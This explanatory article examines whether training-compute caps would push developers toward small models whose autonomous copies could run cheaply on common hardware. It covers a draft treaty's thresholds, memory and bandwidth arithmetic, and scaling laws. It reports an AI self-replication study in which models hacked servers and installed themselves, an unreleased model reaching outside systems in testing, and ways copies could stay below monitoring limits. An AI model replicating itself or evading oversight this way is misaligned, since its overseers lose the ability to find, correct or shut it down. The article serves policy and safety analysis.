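# Training-compute caps, model size and the ease of running autonomous copies of AI models

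## What does a training-compute cap limit, and what is an autonomous copy?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. People who propose such caps want to stop or slow the arrival of AI systems that nobody could control. But a cap might lead developers to put their effort into small models instead, which run on cheap, common hardware. If such a model ever ran copies of itself with no person in charge of them, these autonomous copies might be cheaper to keep running, and harder to find, than copies of a model that needs a rack of data-centre chips.

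### Parameters, weights and compute

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, is a long list of numbers plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The numbers are called parameters, and their count is the model's size. Small models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or trillions. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a program feeds the model text split into tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this for trillions of tokens. Developers then usually add post-training, a shorter stage that trains the model to follow instructions, write code or use tools. Inference means running the finished model to get output, and it doesn't change the parameters.

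Nearly all the work in training and inference consists of multiplying and adding fractional numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs in its training run. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do enormous numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and policy writers use it as a unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent.

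A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A training-compute cap limits the product of a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it is trained on. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could choose to train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or a model of 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

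Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. The 100-billion-parameter model would write a thousand-token answer with 2 × 10^14 FLOP, one five-billionth of its training compute. This gap is a large part of why would-be regulators look at training. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips in one place, while running it may take a handful.

A finished model's parameters, called weights, are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. These files can be copied exactly, and the copy has all the original model's abilities without any retraining. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download,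 and they have no practical way to recall them afterward.

### One concrete cap

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published the text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training as follows.

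| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft limits post-training because of models that already exist. By the drafters' count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but it could forbid large modifications, so the draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

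The ban at 10^24 FLOP would immediately stop developers from training models comparable to some already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both were free to download in 2025. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, which the coalition's technical body could change. They set the ban low because algorithms improve. They use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year, which would be a factor of about 240 over five years. For the same reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods. The drafters warn that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those.

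Enforcement depends on monitoring large sets of chips. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips whose computing capacity or accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s (15,824 trillion operations per second or 1,280 GB). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over a network. All covered clusters must be housed in declared, monitored facilities, but smaller sets may stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

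The chip rule is much better at preventing breaches of the main ban than of the limit on post-training. At full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, ten weeks for 10^23 and two years for 10^24. Real training runs at perhaps half the rated speed, which doubles those times. The owner of an unmonitored set would therefore need around four years to reach the main ban, at 10^24 operations, but only about five months to reach the post-training limit, at 10^23.

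The draft concentrates on preventing dangerous training. It describes controls on inference (running a trained model) as requiring more invasive measures. A model small enough to run on one or two chips needs hardware far below the size of a covered cluster.

The agreement is still a proposal, and its drafters wrote that the political will for it did not exist. As of December 2026, no international cap on training compute is in force. The compute thresholds in existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, bring extra scrutiny to models above them but do not forbid training those models.

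### What makes a copy autonomous

An autonomous copy is a running instance of a model, with its own weights and agent software, that no person controls. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, that copy is not autonomous, because that person controls it. Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to obtain computing resources and start working copies of itself on them without human help.

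*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) divides such a copy into the weights, the prompt, and the harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. In this study from the research group Palisade, open-weight models broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and installed themselves there. The paper also separates capability from propensity, since a model may be able to replicate and never try, or try and fail. A person may also start the replication, for instance a criminal who releases a self-spreading agent and then loses or gives up control of it.

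An autonomous copy is harder to stop if it has its own weights. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sketched a test that asked a model to write a simple worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Each infected machine would run an agent that relied on requests to Anthropic's servers, so the company could stop the worm by refusing the requests. A copy with the weights on its own disk doesn't need those servers. Air and colleagues point out that there is then no single point at which to contain it, so defenders must disable every copy.

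### Replication in company safety policies

That test belonged to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to tie safeguards to what models can do. Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of two triggers for stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included protecting the weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. The other trigger was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The policy gave five sample replication tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3. Anthropic's early guess for the next level included a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, though focused human effort could still stop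 it.

In October 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities at the level first considered did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Air and colleagues note that replication then disappeared from the capability thresholds. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for replication as such.

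OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did the same. Its Preparedness Framework separates tracked categories of risk, for which the company must have safeguards ready, from research categories, which could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company put "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in the research group in April 2025. Air and colleagues describe this as a demotion from tracked status and say that replication ability no longer holds up a release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong at the time, disputes the company's view that the threat was too immature to track, and cites a new benchmark on which models already came close to replicating. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model had reached outside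 systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason for its change was about how much protection a certain level of ability deserves, and OpenAI's was about the maturity of the threat, so neither change is a finding that models cannot replicate. The policies also bind only the companies that wrote them, so neither would cover a small open-weight model from another developer.

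### The argument in four links

The worry about caps joins these pieces into a chain:

1. A cap on training compute leads developers to build smaller models.
2. Smaller models need less hardware to run.
3. Since each copy needs less hardware, autonomous copies are cheaper and can become more numerous.
4. Copies on cheap, common hardware are harder to find and shut down.

This is a hypothesis assembled from works with other purposes. Much of it has a precursor in Kembery's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), which contrasts two pictures of AI. In the "Big Compute" picture, dangerous abilities require huge training runs that few companies can afford. Governance through compute works well here because regulators can use the number of operations to anticipate what a model might do, and inspectors can count the physical data centres. In the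 "Proliferation" picture, abilities spread to models that are small, hidden, open-weight, easy to augment with tools and possibly produced on many scattered machines. Kembery calls a model small if it falls below regulators' thresholds for frontier systems and if many more people can afford to create, run and adapt it. Such models are cheaper to run and easier to hide from a regulator who monitors compute.

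That comes close to the last three links, with two differences. Kembery's small models result from better algorithms and training data, whereas the chain starts from a legal limit. Kembery's discussion of small models is also mainly about people, namely malicious users who gain access and developers who escape oversight. A developer hiding a training run leaves different traces from a model hiding its own running copies, so evidence about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

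The step from size to hardware is the safest of the four links, because a smaller file takes up less memory. The step from cap to size is less secure, because a cap limits parameters and data jointly, and because developers already build small models without one. If they would have built the same models anyway, the cap has added nothing. The step from cheap copies to many copies is weak for a different reason. To multiply without help, a model must break into machines or pay for them, and both take skill, which a cap is meant to limit.

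Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect" that works against the whole chain. If frontier models become good enough to automate AI research, they may find more efficient algorithms, which would quickly reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities and so make small models more capable. A cap that held back the frontier would weaken this effect, so small models might be less capable with a cap than without one.

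## What hardware does one running copy need?

A computer that runs a model must hold all the model's parameters in memory, and it reads many of them again for every token it writes. The machine needs enough memory to run a copy at all, and the speed of that memory largely determines how fast the copy works. The memory needed and the copy's speed can both be calculated from a few published numbers with simple arithmetic.

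### How much memory

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

The weights usually take up most of the memory a running copy needs. Developers have long stored parameters as 16-bit numbers, which occupy two bytes each, so a billion parameters fill 2 GB and a 27-billion-parameter model fills 54 GB. The replication study by Air and colleagues included a model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

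The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far. A language model is a stack of layers, and in the standard design each layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. To avoid processing the earlier tokens again, the software keeps two lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value, in every layer. Several attention "heads" work side by side, each with its own lists, which gives

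cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A fairly typical model of about 30 billion parameters has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores two sets of 128 numbers per token, a key and a value. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.26 MB of memory, so 10,000 tokens need 2.6 GB and 100,000 need 26 GB. Agents easily reach such lengths because files and command output pile up in the context, the text that the model can process at once. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk on running AI models at home, describes local models that support contexts of a million tokens, but contexts that long may far exceed a gaming card's memory.

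Newer designs need a much smaller cache. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of about a million tokens. According to *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, only 24 of its 93 layers use full attention, and these store keys and values in compressed form. The other 69 keep a summary whose size doesn't grow with the text. Based on the published dimensions, the cache for a full context takes roughly 29 GB. Ordinary attention with the same number of heads in every layer would take about 4,800 GB, three times as much as the weights.

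Overhead, which covers scratch space and supporting software, takes perhaps 1 to 2 GB of memory on a single GPU and more when several GPUs share the work. The agent harness is an ordinary program that runs on the machine's main processor and adds almost nothing.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, the software divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block one shared scale. It then rounds each parameter to one of eight sizes from 0 to 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the scale is 1/64, a parameter of 0.037 is 2.37 units. The nearest available size is 2, so the model uses 2/64, or about 0.031, instead. The shared scale takes 8 bits per block, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per parameter.

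Storing the 27-billion-parameter model's weights at 8 bits each reduces their size from 54 GB to 27 GB, and 4 bits reduces it to 13.5 GB. People who run models at home generally find the loss of quality from rounding hard to notice at 8 bits, small at 4, and steep somewhere below 3.

A small loss of accuracy on single questions could still matter to an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and rounding lowers this to 99%. The chance of completing a hundred steps without an error then falls from 61% to 37%. These rates are made up, and agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, but a test made of short questions can still understate the damage.

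Developers can avoid much of the loss by letting the model adapt to the rounding during training. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3 from the first stage of post-training onward. *Kimi K3*, the document released with the weights, reports that the model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8%. So a model with 4-bit weights can have agent skills near the best of mid-2026. The document gives no score for a 16-bit Kimi K3, so the effect of the rounding itself is unknown.

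Releasing models at 4 bits also leaves outsiders little room to shrink them further. Anyone could shrink an older 16-bit model to about a quarter of its size after its release. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, an experimental third-party release, goes below 4 bits and would reduce the weights to about 875 GB if it stored every parameter at 2.5 bits. The model may not keep its agent skills at that precision.

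### How fast a copy can write

To write one token, the chip has to fetch every parameter that the token uses. It does about two operations with each and then needs the next. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second and perform 989 trillion operations, so it has time for nearly 300 operations per byte. A 16-bit parameter needs only one per byte. The arithmetic units spend almost all their time waiting for data, and the memory sets the limit:

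tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. It limits speed because the chip must read the model's weights for every token. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, and the 27-billion-parameter model's weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits, so the chip can generate at most 62 tokens per second. At 4 bits the maximum is 248, so quantization makes a copy faster as well as smaller. In practice, programs commonly reach between half and four fifths of the maximum. Long contexts slow them further because the chip must also read the cache for every token. With 50,000 tokens in context, the typical model above requires reading another 13 GB for each token, about as much as the 4-bit weights.

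Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, meaning used for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 61 GB, but the computer reads only 5 GB per token. The router may pick different experts for the next token, so the computer must keep all of them in memory.

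A desktop computer with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second could therefore write up to 55 tokens per second with this model, compared with four or five for a dense model of the same total size. The 27-billion-parameter model is much smaller but would still be slower than this one, at 20 tokens per second, because it is dense and reads 13.5 GB for each token.

The limit applies to each pass through the weights, and one pass can serve several conversations. If ten agents share one set of weights on the same chip, the chip reads each parameter once per pass and uses it for all ten. Osman reports running roughly 15 agents in parallel with a 27-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020. So the number of machines holding a model can be much lower than the number of agents running.

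A model can process the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic is the bottleneck in reading, unlike in writing. Reading a 100,000-token prompt with the 27-billion-parameter model requires at least 5.4 × 10^15 operations, which take an H100 about 11 seconds at half its rated speed. An ordinary desktop processor that manages 1.5 trillion operations per second would need an hour, a serious handicap for an agent that has to read long files.

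### Three models on real machines

The table compares five kinds of hardware. The speeds are ceilings from the formula, for one conversation with a short context.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Price | 27B dense, 4-bit (tokens/s) | 122B-A10B, 4-bit (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, gaming card from 2020 | 24 GB | 936 | Above its launch price | 69 | Too large |
| RTX 5090, best current gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 | From $6,599 (November 2026) | 133 | Too large |
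| DGX Spark, desktop with shared memory | 128 GB | 273 | $3,999 at launch in 2025 | 20 | 55 |
| H100, data-centre GPU | 80 GB | 3,350 | About $31,000 (2025) | 248 | 670 |
| Server with eight B300 GPUs | Over 2,000 GB | 64,000 | Several hundred thousand dollars | Far more than needed | Far more than needed |

The 27-billion-parameter model is the only one of the three that fits on a gaming card. If its cache is like that of the typical model above, the 4-bit version leaves room for a context of nearly 30,000 tokens on an RTX 3090 and about twice that on an RTX 5090. The 8-bit version still fits on the RTX 5090, but with room for only about 13,000 tokens, which is short for an agent. The 16-bit version needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory, such as the A100 that Air and colleagues used.

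Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs 244 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 122 GB at 8 bits and 61 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version fits on four H100s, the 8-bit version on two and the 4-bit version on one. Air and colleagues ran this model on two H100s, which have 160 GB together, so they must have used a compressed version, probably at 8 bits. The 4-bit version also fits on a desktop with shared memory, in which the main processor and the GPU use one large pool of relatively slow memory. These desktops suit mixture-of-experts models well because such models need a lot of memory but read little of it at a time.

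The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, have grown far beyond what home hardware can run. The current version is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, and Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company released the weights in early November 2026.

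By the simple formula, 2.8 trillion parameters need 5,600 GB at 16 bits, 2,800 GB at 8 and 1,400 GB at 4. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the original download at 1,560 GB, which is larger than the 4-bit estimate. The technical details that SemiAnalysis collected explain the difference. Moonshot AI rounded only the experts that the router chooses from, and left the attention layers and several other parts at 16 bits. The experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters and take up 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits each. The other 56 billion or so take up 112 GB, for a total of 1,558 GB.

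Those unrounded parts also slow the model down. For each token, the computer reads 49 billion parameters from the chosen experts, or 26 GB, and all 56 billion unrounded parameters, or about 111 GB. The total is 137 GB, compared with 52 GB for a fully 4-bit model with 104 billion active parameters. A server with eight B300s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with more than 250 GB of memory each, could generate at most about 470 tokens per second for one user. In practice it would be much slower, because the eight GPUs must exchange results in every layer.

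Dell's edition of the Moonshot AI document lists one compatible Dell machine, the XE9780 with B300 GPUs. Older servers have too little memory to run a copy on their own. Moonshot AI also tested the model on Nvidia's H200, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but a server with eight H200s has only 1,128 GB, so a copy would need at least two.

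Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators, but this advice is for companies with many customers, and a single copy can run on fewer. Each layer has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, so a few simultaneous conversations will mostly use different experts and share little of the work of reading expert weights from memory. Each token from a lone copy therefore costs more than one from a large provider, which can spread the experts over many chips and keep them all busy with thousands of conversations.

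### Models that don't fit on one GPU

Someone with too little GPU memory can keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is called offloading. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits is too large for an RTX 3090, but 20 GB of its weights could go on the card and the other 7 GB in ordinary memory, which a desktop processor reads at about 90 GB per second. For each token, the card would take 21 milliseconds to process its share and the processor would take 78, more than three quarters of the total. The copy would write about 10 tokens per second, compared with 35 on a card with the same bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model.

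Mixture-of-experts models lose less speed, because the computer can keep the parts that every token uses on the GPU and leave the experts in ordinary memory. For Kimi K3, the always-used parts would fit on one H200 with 141 GB. A large server processor can read about 600 GB per second from ordinary memory. By the formula, each token would take 23 milliseconds on the H200 plus 43 on the processor, for a ceiling of about 15 tokens per second. That is slow but usable. This setup needs one data-centre GPU instead of eight, but also about 1,500 GB of ordinary memory, which few machines outside data centres have.

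A disk is much cheaper than memory but much slower. The fastest drives for desktop computers read about 14 GB per second. If Kimi K3's weights had to be read entirely from such a drive, each token would take ten seconds and a thousand-token answer almost three hours. The 4-bit Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could write nearly three tokens per second from the same drive, because it reads much less data per token. An agent can work at that speed on tasks that aren't urgent, though it would take four days to write a million tokens.

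The remaining option is to split the model across several machines, in one of two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers and passes its result to the next. The result for one token is 10 to 15 KB, which a home internet connection can carry. But the machines work one after another, so extra machines add memory but don't speed up a single conversation, and each handover adds a delay. With ten machines in different cities and 50 milliseconds per handover, a copy could write at most two tokens per second.

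In tensor parallelism, the chips split every layer and work on it at the same time, so their memory bandwidths add up. They have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 128 times per token in a model with 64 layers. Inside a server, where each exchange takes a few microseconds, the exchanges add about a millisecond per token. Over the internet, at 50 milliseconds each, they would add more than six seconds. Tensor parallelism is therefore fast only when the chips are close together, usually in one server or rack.

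Gaming cards can replace a data-centre server in this way, but this is expensive. Storing Kimi K3's weights alone would take 49 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $323,000 at November's lowest price and draw as much power as a small apartment building.

### Where home hardware ends, and what memory prices have done to it

A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and a moderate context. This is roughly the largest model that fits on hardware ordinary people own in large numbers. The research group Epoch AI chose models with at most 33 billion parameters for its study of a single gaming card.

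The next tier up is equipment that a private person can buy but few do. Osman's largest example of a model that runs on such equipment is GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs at least 372 GB of memory. Osman says it runs on eight RTX PRO 6000s, workstation cards with 96 GB each, or on a DGX Station, Nvidia's largest deskside computer. The DGX Station's GPU has less than 300 GB of fast memory, so part of the model has to be stored in the main processor's slower memory.

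All of this falls below the draft treaty's monitoring limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, but Kimi K3 at its published precision would exceed the limit if it had to be held entirely in GPU memory. The 2.5-bit version would fit, and so would the setup with one H200, because ordinary memory doesn't count toward the limit.

These boundaries are measured in gigabytes, and the models that fit within them keep getting more capable. Osman expects a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Osman's company helps customers run AI on their own machines, so it has a stake in such forecasts.

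Meanwhile the hardware has become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 went on sale in early 2025 at a list price of $1,999, and Epoch AI still put it below $2,500 in a comparison whose newest model dates from August 2025. By the second half of 2026 the American price had reached about $4,900, up 41% from February by TechSpot's calculation. On November 15 the cheapest one at Newegg, a large American online shop, cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Athow (2026) notes in *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299* that the whole computer costs barely more than the card alone.

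Prices of cheaper cards have since risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the lowest available price of each card in ten countries and found an overall rise of 35% in three months. In the United States, the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in one month.

The main cause is the demand for memory from AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) blames enormous orders for those centres, and mentions reports that Nvidia gives its memory to whichever products earn the most per gigabyte. A gaming card with a lot of memory earns relatively little per gigabyte. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reported October rumours that Nvidia had discontinued the RTX 5090, which the company denied.

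The RTX 5090 costs $62 per gigabyte of memory at its list price and $206 at November's price. An H100 cost about $390 per gigabyte in 2025, based on the treaty drafters' estimate of $500,000 for sixteen. If H100 prices have stayed near that level, the gaming card has gone from about a sixth of the H100's price per gigabyte to more than half. A small model still needs far fewer gigabytes than a large one, so the hardware for each copy remains much cheaper. But anyone who buys new gaming cards to run small models now pays more than three times the list price, while the cards people already own can run the same models as before.

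## What model sizes would developers choose under a cap?

A gaming graphics card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Whether a training-compute cap would lead developers to build models that small depends on how they split the compute between model size and training text. Training compute is six times the active parameters times the training tokens, so a developer at the cap who doubles one has to halve the other.

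### The compute-optimal size

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for the split that gives the lowest prediction error. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fitted this formula to more than 400 trained models:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text are. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. Both have diminishing returns, so a developer should divide compute between the two. At the best split, a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the error equally.

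The two exponents are almost equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that an exponent of 0.35 and a B of 2.85 times A give the well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla used this ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

If D is 20 × N, or 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N². The compute-optimal size of a dense model is therefore the square root of (compute / 120). The table also gives the sizes at 200 tokens per parameter, which is closer to the ratio developers use in practice.

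| Training compute (FLOP) | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Size at 200 tokens per parameter | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | 9 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 29 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 91 billion | 18 trillion |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 289 billion | 58 trillion |

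The compute-optimal model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a cap that cuts compute a hundredfold shrinks the model only tenfold. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the compute-optimal model has 91 billion parameters and takes up 46 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It would fit on one H100 but not on any gaming card.

Later work has questioned the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter more than the square-root relationship between compute and model size. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) predicts from theory that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, and finds the same growth in two collections of training runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, which showed no clear trend as compute grew.

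*Skaling*, a paper from Meta (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), revises the formula itself. It found that the original formula is least accurate for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. The original treats the effects of size and text as independent, but increasing both lowers a model's error by more than the sum of the separate gains. Videau and colleagues corrected this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power fitted to the data. At the compute of frontier models, the two formulas' best ratios of text to model size differ by a factor of 100, and the corrected formula followed the measured optimum more closely. But the largest runs the team did itself used only about 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the draft cap.

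Quadrupling the ratio of training tokens to parameters only halves the model's size, again because of the square root. At 10^24 FLOP, a ratio of 10 gives 129 billion parameters and a ratio of 40 gives 65 billion, both too large for a gaming graphics card.

### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Most developers use far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter.

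They do this because the rule minimizes training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. Suppose a developer replaces the 91-billion-parameter model in the table with one half its size. According to the DeepMind formula, the smaller model reaches the same error with 2.5 times as much text. Training then takes 1.25 × 10^24 operations, a quarter more, but the finished model uses 9 × 10^10 fewer operations per token. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.7 trillion tokens. A service with a million users who each use 100,000 tokens a day would process that many in four weeks.

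A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out this trade-off, since the smaller model needs more training compute than the larger one. The developer could still build a small model, but it would have a higher error. The next table uses the same formula to estimate how much higher. Its last column gives the training compute at which a compute-optimal model would have the same error.

| Tokens per parameter, at 10^24 FLOP | Size | Training tokens | Equivalent compute-optimal training (FLOP) |
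|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 80 | 46 billion | 3.7 trillion | 0.85 × 10^24 |
| 200 | 29 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.64 × 10^24 |
| 1,900 | 9 billion | 18 trillion | 0.19 × 10^24 |

A 29-billion-parameter model, which fits on a gaming card, performs as if the cap were about a third lower. Five months of better algorithms would make up the loss, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume. For a 9-billion-parameter model, it would take about a year and a half. The last row is the least certain because Videau and colleagues found the formula unreliable for heavily overtrained models.

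Many developers would probably accept the loss at 29 billion parameters. Small models are even more attractive for agents that try a problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who accounts for the compute used by repeated attempts should choose a smaller model and train it on more text.

But developers already build models of this size without a cap, and train them on more text than a cap would allow. The dense 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* used 22 trillion tokens, so training it took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the draft limit. The limit would allow a model of that size only 5.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on 22 trillion tokens, took about 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. So a cap at this level would restrict dense models made for the best gaming cards but hardly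 affect those made for laptops. A developer might make up for some of the missing text with distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs.

### A cap counts active parameters and ignores memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameters that count toward a cap may be a tenth or even a thirtieth of the parameters a computer has to store. A cap therefore doesn't limit how much memory a model needs.

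Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 27 billion parameters on that much text would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the draft cap. A 35B-A3B model, with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, would need more memory than the dense model, but training it would take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap.

That calculation doesn't show whether the sparse model would perform well, but *K2-Horizon* provides a real comparison. Its developers trained a sparse 36B-A4B model on the same text as their dense 32-billion-parameter model, which has seven times as many active parameters. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. Training it took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have kept it under the cap that the dense model exceeds by a factor of four.

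In this pair the sparse model needs only an eighth more memory. At 4 bits per parameter it still fits on a gaming card, where it would generate text several times faster than the dense model. The trade-off between compute and memory can be much less favorable. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens, a dense one with 8.6 billion parameters and a sparse one with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. The sparse model took less than half the compute (2.4 × 10^23 FLOP against 5.4 × 10^23) but needs nearly four times the memory.

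A developer who wants the most capable model for a fixed amount of compute has reason to make it larger and sparser. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that larger and sparser models do better on the same budget, and that one sparse model performed like a dense model with more than seven times its active parameters. The developer of the South Korean model A.X K2 had a fixed budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their rated speed. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team raised the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. The model has 688 billion parameters in total.

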